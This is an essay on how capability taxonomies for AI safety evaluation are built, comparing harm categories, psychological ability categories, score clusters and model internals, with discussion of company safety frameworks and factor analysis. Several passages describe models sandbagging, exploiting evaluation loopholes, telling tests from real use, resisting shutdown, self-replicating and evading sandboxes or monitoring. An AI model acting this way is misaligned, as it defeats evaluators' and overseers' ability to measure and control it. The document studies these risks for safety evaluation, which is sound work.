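# Should Capability Taxonomies for AI Evaluation Follow Model Internals or Human Categories?

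## What a capability taxonomy does and four ways to build one

A capability taxonomy is a set of categories that people use to test what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, report the results, and compare them with levels at which the system would be dangerous. AI companies, government institutes and university researchers use a variety of taxonomies. Some have categories like "cybersecurity" and "biological and chemical", while others have "memory", "attention" and "reasoning", which come from the study of the human mind. Researchers have also begun to derive categories from the AI systems themselves, using either their test scores or the numbers they compute internally. These categories may not match the ones an expert would draw up, and when they do not, whoever designs a safety evaluation has to choose between the two.

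These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn to continue or respond to text by training on huge amounts of it. With the right tools, they can also write and run code, search the web and operate other software.

### Capabilities and the tests for them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, defines a capability by what a system can do, how well, and under which conditions. A model may fail at a task because the prompt was poor, because it lacked a tool, or because its training taught it to refuse. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, account for such failures by saying that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks to avoid assuming that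 models are agents. A capability is therefore what a model can do when it is well prompted, has the tools it needs, and "tries".

What a model tends to do is a separate matter, its propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It may have all the skill it needs to find the best allocation and still hand out work unfairly, because it leans towards one gender or age group. The difference also appears in the mathematics. For capabilities they start from a standard formula in educational testing:

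P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success changes as θ passes b. When θ equals b, the chance is one half, and more capability never lowers it. But too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little. For example, a very reckless gambler and a very timid one both pass up the best bet. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which leaves a middle range of the propensity where the model does well.

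Using one θ for many tasks in the capability formula implicitly assumes that whatever enables a model to do some of them will also enable it to do the rest. A taxonomy determines how many θs there are and which tasks share one.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The evaluator needs a set of queries and a rule for what counts as success. For two-digit addition, each query is a pair of numbers, and success is giving the right sum. Most capabilities of interest are harder to define. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the tester has only Yuan vases, Kevin's results are evidence about his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Every evaluation has this problem to some degree, because nobody can test everything that a category covers.

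The evaluator also decides which tools the model may use, how much computation it gets, what to measure and what to compare the result with. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) sets out these choices so that outsiders can compare evaluations. This matters because developers and regulators use the results to judge whether a system is safe to release, and businesses use them to judge whether it can take over a task. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring them.

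### What the categories decide

An evaluator whose taxonomy includes "theory of mind" will look for tests of it, and one whose taxonomy lacks that heading probably will not. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 15,934 conference papers on language models into a taxonomy of 14 domains and 91 subskills to find out which capabilities researchers had studied. Understanding the meaning of language received direct attention in 22.3% of the papers and reasoning in 21.3%, while six of the 14 domains appeared in fewer than 2%. Measuring neglect is a good use of a taxonomy, but the measurement covers only the capabilities on the list and would leave out any that psychologists never had reason to name.

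Categories also determine which results an evaluator averages together. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theories of capability behind AI evaluations, gives the example of a benchmark whose questions mix spelling, phonology and causal reasoning. A score of 60% could mean 60% on each, or 90%, 90% and 0%. Splitting the benchmark by task doesn't always help. Fang and colleagues point out that a model that fails a reasoning task may have reasoned badly, lost track of something it had read, or attended to the wrong part of the question. These failures need different remedies but produce the same score.

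In safety work the categories have direct consequences, because developers attach thresholds to them. Company safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, state what level of capability calls for what safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models of a new family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as "High" in AI self-improvement. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra reached the top level, "Critical", in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company responded with stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved copies, monitoring of all the model's tool use, and an evaluation that could block use even by OpenAI's own staff. A cybersecurity rating triggered these measures, not a rating for reasoning or planning, although finding an unknown flaw and working out how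 to exploit it plainly takes both.

Evaluators can also miss capabilities that a taxonomy leaves out. Tests readily show that a model can do something, but Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that tests rarely provide rigorous evidence that it cannot. They treat the problem as a statistical test on a number of independent trials. To rule out, with 95% confidence, that a model succeeds one time in a hundred, an evaluator needs 299 independent attempts with no successes. Even then, the conclusion holds only for the kind of task attempted. If a dangerous capability falls between two headings, nobody will have run those attempts. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could also escape detection before release because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Better testing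 under the existing headings might fix that problem, but it would not help detect a capability that no heading covers.

### Four bases for grouping

Safety evaluators usually use harm categories, each of which groups whatever could help cause one kind of damage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its evaluations cover domains critical to national security and public safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a longer list: cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge; psychological manipulation; deception; AI research and development; and autonomy without constraint. Two of these, deception and autonomy, describe how a system might act rather than a kind of damage, and either could contribute to several of the other dangers.

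Whether a capability belongs in a harm category depends partly on facts outside the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. It describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, tested whether people could complete the multistage work itself and found no significant effect. The same model can therefore be much more dangerous in a well-equipped laboratory than in the hands of a novice.

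A taxonomy can also draw on psychology and group tasks by human ability, meaning the kind of mental work a person would need to do them. Fang and colleagues' 14 domains are of this type, as are the 14 abilities that Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* presents for comparing people with machines. Researchers who agree on this basis can still disagree about the categories. The two lists happen to be the same length, but Hernández-Orallo's treats navigation and auditory processing as separate abilities, while Fang and colleagues' includes moral reasoning and cultural competence.

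They also acknowledge the weakness of this basis. Hernández-Orallo explains that a taxonomy built on human populations may group fundamentally different things because they go together in people, and may split similar things because the human brain handles them in separate modules. The rule behind the 14 abilities is therefore to separate two abilities if some natural or artificial system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which contains another taxonomy of this type, concedes that parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to AI systems and that these systems probably have processes humans lack. Fang and colleagues state explicitly that their taxonomy does not model what happens inside a language model.

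"Human categories" thus covers both harm categories, which describe the damage someone could do with a system, and ability categories, which describe the kinds of mental work the system can do. Memory contributes to nearly every harm, and a single harm such as a cyberattack draws on memory, planning, language and more. Evidence that a model's internal workings don't separate memory from reasoning would challenge the ability categories. Rejecting the harm categories would take a further argument, because they don't describe internal workings.

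An analyst can group tasks by models' scores, without deciding beforehand which tasks belong together. The analyst makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each task, then looks for columns that rise and fall together. Two tasks belong to the same score cluster if the models that do well at one also tend to do well at the other. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reduces such a table to eight underlying skills. Some are familiar, such as graduate-level reasoning, but "entailment and bias" combines working out whether one sentence follows from another with social prejudice, which few psychology textbooks would group together. The paper doesn't claim that eight is the only correct number. Such a grouping also depends on the models and benchmarks used, a dependence that newer methods try to avoid, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain.

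The remaining basis for a taxonomy is the inside of the model. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units that pass numbers to one another. Its parameters are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed, and they determine how the network turns an input into an output. Its activations are the numbers the units produce along the way, which change with each input. The activations at one layer form a long list, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A direction in that space defines a weighted sum that turns the list into a single score. When that score is high for inputs that share a recognisable property, such as being in French, researchers call the direction a feature. They often look for features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained for this purpose.

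None of this shows that the model uses a feature for anything. To test that, researchers use ablation, in which they switch off part of the model and see which abilities get worse. If switching off one part harms two tasks but not a third, that is some evidence that the first two share mechanisms. An internal cluster is a group of tasks or inputs that a model handles with similar activations, features or parameters.

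In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) argue for grouping capabilities by model internals. They ran the same worked mathematics solutions through two small models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and computed the directions along which each model's activations varied most. The leading direction in Llama ran from symbolic calculus to conceptual reasoning about things like graphs, while in Qwen it ran from calculus to proofs about strategies in games. The texts were identical, so the difference came from the models. An internal taxonomy may therefore need redrawing for each new model, which is awkward for a regulator who wants one threshold for all of them. Kang and colleagues argue for internal grouping when the aim is to intervene on a particular model, by choosing its training data or steering its behaviour, but a safety evaluation often has other aims.

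### Where the groupings could part

A programmer's software crashes, and a biologist's procedure for copying DNA yields nothing. Each compares what should have happened with what did, lists the possible causes, changes one thing and tries again. An expert in harm would put helping the programmer under cyber, because finding a fault in code is close to finding a hole to exploit, and helping the biologist under biology, because troubleshooting is one of the skills a laboratory novice lacks. An ability taxonomy would probably put both under reasoning or planning. A taxonomy built from scores would group them only if models that are good at one tended to be good at the other.

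Now suppose that a model uses much the same machinery to repair code and to troubleshoot laboratory work. This is hypothetical, but ablation could test it by switching off the parts that are most active when the model repairs code and checking whether its laboratory advice also gets worse. If the machinery were shared, a developer who trained the model on more code might unintentionally improve its laboratory troubleshooting, and an evaluator who tested cyber and biology on separate schedules might not think to retest biology. The two capabilities would still not be equally dangerous, because a repaired program can run immediately, while a biologist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

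The question is which grouping should structure safety evaluations when groupings by harm, human ability, scores and model internals differ. It has the same form as a dispute in biology between phenetics, which classifies organisms by overall similarity, and cladistics, which classifies them by common descent. The question is ambiguous because "structure" can mean three things.

Evaluators can use a capability taxonomy to choose tests, set thresholds, or explain results. If an internal cluster joined repair in code and repair in the laboratory, evaluators would have a reason to test both whenever either improved, even if the two were listed under different headings. Setting a threshold means fixing the level of capability at which a developer must add safeguards. This requires knowing what the model would enable someone to do, which depends partly on facts that a map of activations doesn't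 contain, such as the price of laboratory equipment. Explaining results means saying why a model passed or failed and whether it would do the same on untried tasks. Shared internal machinery would be a good explanation of why skill in repairing code carried over to the laboratory, while the label "biological" would not explain it.

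## Starting from the decision: how safety frameworks draw their categories

AI companies have published the categories for which they set thresholds, and a few have explained how they chose those categories. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies. It describes capability thresholds as levels of capability that would pose severe risk and require strong new mitigations. This description includes a harm and a response, but does not specify how the model produces the capability or which human ability it resembles.

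### OpenAI's criteria and levels

The fullest account of how a company picks its categories is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. It covers only "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category, with regular tests and safeguards planned in advance, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

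- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the area contains a plausible threat model, meaning a stated path from the capability through an actor and a series of steps, that ends in severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of actor, using the tools of about 2021.
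- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it once the process has begun.

Only the "measurable" criterion is about tests, and even those have to track the harm. The other criteria depend heavily on the world outside the model. If governments learned to stop any outbreak within days, biological capability might no longer count as irremediable, even though the models hadn't changed.

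Three capabilities met the criteria in 2025. OpenAI gives each two levels. At "High", a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release. At "Critical", a model opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires the safeguards during development.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical | Safeguards required at High |
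|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and Chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole cycle of making one without human intervention | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release; protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use |
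| AI Self-improvement | Has the impact of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Security controls |

Most of these levels describe what a model helps someone do, or whose work it replaces. A model with an expert's knowledge of virology could fall short of High if only experts could use its advice. A benchmark of virology questions would not reveal this, because it measures the model's knowledge without testing whether a novice could use it.

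In August 2026, after preliminary evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced an approach that would extend beyond the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. When OpenAI judged Astra, it still used the two alternative conditions from version 2.

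### Why "Model Autonomy" became three categories

The framework's first version had a category called Model Autonomy. Version 2 divides it into AI Self-improvement, Long-range Autonomy, and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. Long-range Autonomy is a model's ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation is its ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources.

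All three abilities need planning, persistence and recovery from mistakes over a long task, so an ability taxonomy might well keep them together. OpenAI separated them because they lead to different harms and need different tests. Self-improvement could rapidly accelerate AI capabilities in a way that would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse. OpenAI judged that the threat models for the other two were not yet mature enough, so it made them Research Categories, which it studies without giving them High and Critical levels. An improvement in one ability may still be a reason to retest the others, because a model may use some of the same machinery for all three.

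The remaining Research Categories are Sandbagging, Undermining Safeguards, and Nuclear and Radiological. Sandbagging means performing significantly differently on a test than under real conditions, for instance by deliberately doing badly. OpenAI defines both it and Undermining Safeguards as an "ability and propensity", so these two categories combine what a model can do with what it tends to do. A model that could cheat on its tests but never did would be hard to classify. Nuclear weapons meet the criterion of severity, but the risk is hard to measure because much of the relevant expertise is classified and OpenAI cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting. A category's place on the list is therefore a poor guide to how severe the harm would be.

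OpenAI also allows one category to depend on another. A model that is strong in both cybersecurity and long-range autonomy might bypass its sandbox or monitoring software, and OpenAI could then lose the ability to track every other risk. A High rating in cybersecurity therefore calls for protection against misalignment, meaning against a model that causes harm with no malicious user involved. Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) points out that cybersecurity is the only category to trigger such protection. OpenAI does ask for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any Tracked Category, but it lists that requirement under Long-range Autonomy as a "potential response".

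Overlap also complicates the definitions. OpenAI's Autonomous Replication and Adaptation category excludes anything that also uses a capability from a Tracked Category. A model that copied itself by breaking into someone's server would presumably count under cybersecurity, while one that rented the server with stolen money might not, though both would be doing much the same thing. OpenAI drew the line this way so that each danger has one set of safeguards.

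### Persuasion, dropped and then restored

Version 1 also had a category for persuasion. OpenAI removed it in 2025, saying that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society would have to respond to persuasive AI, but denied that this excused OpenAI. Mowshowitz quoted version 1's Critical threshold, which described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A model that could do this would be capable of severe harm by almost any definition. OpenAI's reasons support the view that the models of 2025 were far from this threshold better than they support removing it.

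The category came back a year later because of the law. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its four categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The framework also covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Harmful manipulation has no graded levels, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will often deal with it better than testing beforehand.

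When OpenAI (2026) announced its new legal framework, it said the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", so the company now works with two taxonomies. They are similar on cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the top two tiers of the legal framework largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical. But self-improvement, a separate category in the Preparedness Framework, is part of loss of control in the legal framework. The tiers for loss of control combine skill at long projects with the ability to evade monitoring, so a model that outperformed the best experts at complex projects but could not evade monitoring would not fit neatly into any of them.

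The EU code names the same four risks and separately lists the model capabilities and propensities that can give rise to them. Long-horizon planning is one of the capabilities, and misalignment with human intent is one of the propensities. The law therefore uses ability categories to describe sources of risk, which a provider considers when assessing one of the four risks.

### General ability inside harm categories

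Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses ability categories in much the same way. It first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines each "Critical Capability Level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow such a path. Its domains are CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for machine learning research and misalignment. In April 2026, DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that appear at lower levels of capability. One of these covers stealth and situational awareness, which DeepMind includes because of what a misaligned model could do with them, although they sound like mental abilities.

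DeepMind also says that assessing any of these risks will involve "cross-cutting capabilities" such as agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding. It uses scores on general benchmarks to help decide when to reassess a model. It repeats the full assessment if a new version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and the improvement could undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable. DeepMind may also run lighter versions of its risk-specific tests, which could detect a narrow gain in a dangerous skill that general benchmarks might not show.

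Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) brings general ability further in. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has four thresholds:

- helping people with a basic technical background to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings;
- automated research and development in key domains.

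None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks, which OpenAI tracks closely. Known and new biological weapons have separate thresholds, whereas OpenAI treats them as two levels of one category. The threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on use, because it applies to AI that has some capacity for autonomy and subterfuge, that people rely on heavily, and that has extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore cross it by using an existing model for more important work, and no test of the model alone would detect the change.

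For automated research, Anthropic currently looks only at research on AI. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically. This requires that Anthropic observes or expects progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and that it is plausible that automation is a substantial cause. The pace must also be double the fastest that the company has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models.

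Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, which squares the yearly growth factor rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate, because progress may not rise in proportion to research inputs.

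Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it has revised the wording twice since April 2026. One difficulty was choosing a baseline to compare progress with. For example, if other sources of improvement were running out, the pace of progress might halve without AI tools but hold steady with them. AI would then be doubling the pace relative to that baseline, but Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and the most likely future in this case might be continued steady progress.

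The word "aggregate" poses a harder problem. If models began to improve twice as fast at mathematics and programming but no faster at anything else, the weight given to each subject would determine whether their aggregate capability was improving twice as fast. The weights would matter less if models' scores on most tasks rose and fell together, which is an empirical question. Anthropic's example avoids choosing weights by measuring computing power and algorithmic efficiency, but these are inputs to a model, and the threshold concerns the resulting capability. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold defined by harm therefore depends partly on a measure of general capability, and nobody has settled how to construct one.

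OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement uses a similar measure with a different threshold. One of its two indicators is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If automation tripled the pace of progress at both companies, the speedup would probably meet Anthropic's threshold but would not meet OpenAI's indicator.

### What a rival taxonomy must supply

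Anyone replacing these categories with clusters found in test scores or activations would have to supply what developers now get from the categories, most obviously a path to harm. OpenAI requires such a path before it tracks a capability, and DeepMind derives its levels from such paths. A cluster doesn't specify an actor, a series of steps or a victim. An analyst can add these by asking what a criminal could do with a model that was good at everything in the cluster, but that means building a harm category on top of the cluster.

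The category also needs a level that evaluators can measure, because knowing that two tasks belong together doesn't settle how much skill at them is too much. Anthropic said in 2025 that its thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so the lines are partly a matter of judgement. The measurements are also rough. OpenAI runs automated tests that stand in for the real threshold, and treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what users might get out of the model. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. One model may therefore be rated High because it showed the capability, and another because its tests were inconclusive.

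Developers already rely on comparisons between models, including other companies' models. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in a category if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk. DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it judges how much risk a release would add. Harm categories make such comparisons possible in principle, because two very different models can help a novice make the same weapon, but developers use different baselines. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's baseline for new biological weapons is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that internal clusters may not carry over from one model to another at all, in which case a rating such as "High in cluster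 7" might have no meaning for the next model.

Outsiders must also be able to check the result, since a company that rates its own models has an interest in the answer. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide whose arguments are adequate. It promises a full external review when a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Some current harm categories are much easier for outsiders to check than others. A government institute with access to a model can test whether it helps novices in a laboratory, but it would need OpenAI's own records to find out whether the company's researchers work as if each had a skilled assistant. DeepMind similarly judges its machine learning thresholds partly on evidence of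 its own research progress. To check a rating based on an internal cluster, an outsider would need the model's activations or parameters as well as its answers, and some reason to believe that the cluster exists.

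## Testing human ability categories against models' scores

Frameworks organized around harms still rely partly on measures of general ability. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires a measure of aggregate capability, and Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks to decide when to reassess a model. Both tasks would be easier if models' abilities fell into a few known categories. Psychologists have looked for such categories in people for a century, and many AI researchers start from theirs. Anyone with enough scores can check whether models that do well on one task in a category also tend to do well on the others.

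### Taxonomies borrowed from psychology

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges human cognitive abilities in three levels, with general ability at the top, broad abilities below it, and narrower abilities within each broad one. The broad abilities include reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, working memory, visual processing and processing speed. Psychologists identified them largely by finding which test scores go together. For example, people who do well on one test of working memory tend to do well on others, so psychologists treat working memory as one ability. The categories that AI researchers borrow from this theory are therefore also clusters of scores, but from people rather than models.

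*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) adapts the theory to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as matching a well-educated adult across the whole range of cognition. Its ten domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each counts for a tenth of the total, by choice rather than measurement, so a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score 90%.

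Google DeepMind's list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also has ten entries, but different ones. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these faculties. The list omits speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. DeepMind proposes giving the same tasks to an AI system and a broad sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty.

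Fang and colleagues arrange their 14 domains and 91 subskills in three layers, with perception, attention and memory at the bottom, language and reasoning in the middle, and abilities like planning and moral judgement at the top. They place each domain according to how early children develop it and which other abilities seem to support it, and they offer the links between layers as hypotheses to test. Language models can depart from this order by doing well at difficult multi-step reasoning while still making mistakes in counting, a pattern Fang and colleagues call "ability inversion".

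### How factor analysis finds groups

Factor analysis is a statistical method that tries to account for a large table of scores with a few hidden quantities. It assumes that

z = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + ε

where z is a model's score on a task, measured in standard deviations above or below the average model. The f's are latent factors, which nobody observes directly and which differ from model to model. The λ's, or loadings, differ from task to task and say how much each factor contributes to the score. The noise term ε covers whatever the factors leave out. Each f is like a θ in the formula for capability, and the method lets the scores influence how many θs there are and which tasks share one.

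Suppose that an analyst has two uncorrelated factors and three tasks with these invented loadings:

| Task | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing code | 0.8 | 0 | 64% |
| Troubleshooting laboratory work | 0.7 | 0.4 | 65% |
| Virology quiz | 0.2 | 0.9 | 85% |

The last column is the sum of the squared loadings. A model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on factor 1 and 0.5 below on factor 2 should score 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.85 standard deviations above average at laboratory troubleshooting. To get the correlation between two tasks, the analyst multiplies their loadings on each factor and adds the results. This gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.56 for code repair and laboratory troubleshooting, but only 0.16 for code repair and the virology quiz. In practice, the analyst starts with the correlations and works out the loadings from them.

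An analyst could reasonably call factor 1 "troubleshooting" and factor 2 "knowledge of biology", but other loadings fit the same correlations equally well. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to 0.57 and −0.57 for code repair, 0.78 and −0.21 for laboratory troubleshooting, and 0.78 and 0.49 for the quiz. The first factor then looks like general ability, and the second looks like a leaning towards biology and away from code. Analysts usually prefer a rotation that leaves each task with a few large loadings, because the factors are then easier to name. This convention is reasonable, but the named factors still depend partly on the analyst's choice of rotation.

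### One dimension, or eight

Models' scores on different tests correlate more strongly than people's do. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between cognitive tests in people at about 0.45 to 0.50. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found an average of 0.73 for 591 models on 12 tests, with a general factor that correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. But Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks. Burnell is also the first author of DeepMind's taxonomy, whose ten faculties come from research on people.

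*From Benchmarks to Skills* derived its eight factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. Some similar tasks loaded on different factors, including two datasets that both test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. A test of faithful summarising shared a factor with mathematics, perhaps because both reward exactness. Two language models proposed names for the factors based on summaries of the main tasks in each. Some factors are weaker than others, and even the strongest task under "social and ethical judgment" has a loading of 0.38, which means the factor explains only about 14% of the variation in that task. The average of the eight skill scores also correlated less strongly with people's preferences between chatbots (0.73) than a plain average of the task scores did (about 0.86). The eight skills may still help describe how two models with the same average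 differ.

A 2026 clustering of benchmarks used a simpler measure, which treated two benchmarks as similar if the models tested on both were about as far from the average on one as on the other. Three clustering methods worked best when they sorted the 27 benchmarks into four groups. One group combined software engineering and office work with chess puzzles. Another combined graduate science and competition mathematics with a game of guessing where a photograph was taken. A third combined factual questions with writing, and the fourth seemed to contain benchmarks that didn't fit elsewhere. Chess may belong with software engineering because both require planning many steps, but nobody has tested that explanation. Some of the comparisons also relied on only a few models that had been tested on both benchmarks.

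Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks grouped into the usual subject categories. The median correlation between rankings was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Knowing that two tests are both about mathematics, for example, therefore helps only a little in predicting how similarly models will rank on them.

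Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a second dimension in models' scores, though its statistical significance was borderline. The first dimension accounted for about half of the variance, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. Models high on the second were good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The author's colleague recognised this pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models, which filled the top five places on that dimension.

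Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce a large general component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

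The difference matters for safety. In a deep world, DeepMind could use general benchmarks to judge when dangerous skills had probably improved. In a contingent world, a developer could buy training data for one dangerous skill and improve that skill without changing the general score much. The choice of weights in Anthropic's aggregate measure would also matter more.

### Testing the psychologists' groups against random ones

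In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether one human list of abilities sorts tasks correctly, which counting factors does not show. They gave 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, text versions of 13 tasks that psychologists use with people. They sorted the tasks in advance into working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory (memory for particular events), social reasoning and metacognition. Then they held out one family of models at a time, such as Llama or Gemma, and predicted how it would score on each task.

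Hou and colleagues first predicted a model's score on each task using only what the other 12 tasks had in common. They then added the model's average on the other tasks from the same group, which should have improved the prediction if the groups were right for models. Adding this average cut the typical error by 3%, with an uncertainty interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. They also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15% did at least as well as the psychologists' groups.

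A weak test could produce the same result even if the groups were right, so Hou and colleagues simulated scores in which the groups were about as distinct as they are in people. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5% of random groupings did as well as the psychologists' grouping, so the test could probably have detected groups that distinct. The evidence that people and models differ is weaker. Scores on tasks from the same group were more closely related in people than in models, but the gap was so uncertain that there may be no difference.

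Groups taken from the scores did no better than the human grouping. When Hou and colleagues chose groups from correlations in the other model families, the error fell by only 0.8%, again with a wide interval. Both groupings may have failed because 13 short tasks have little structure left once general ability is accounted for. The study included no closed models and none larger than 141 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading models, which are most likely to cross safety thresholds.

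### Whether a test measures the same thing in a model

A test has measurement invariance if it works the same way in different groups of test-takers. Take a person and a model with exactly the same working memory. They should have the same chance of each possible score on a working memory test. *Position* states the condition as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the latent ability, g is the group (people or models), and F gives the chance of scoring at or below each value. People and models with the same ability should have the same chance of getting any given score.

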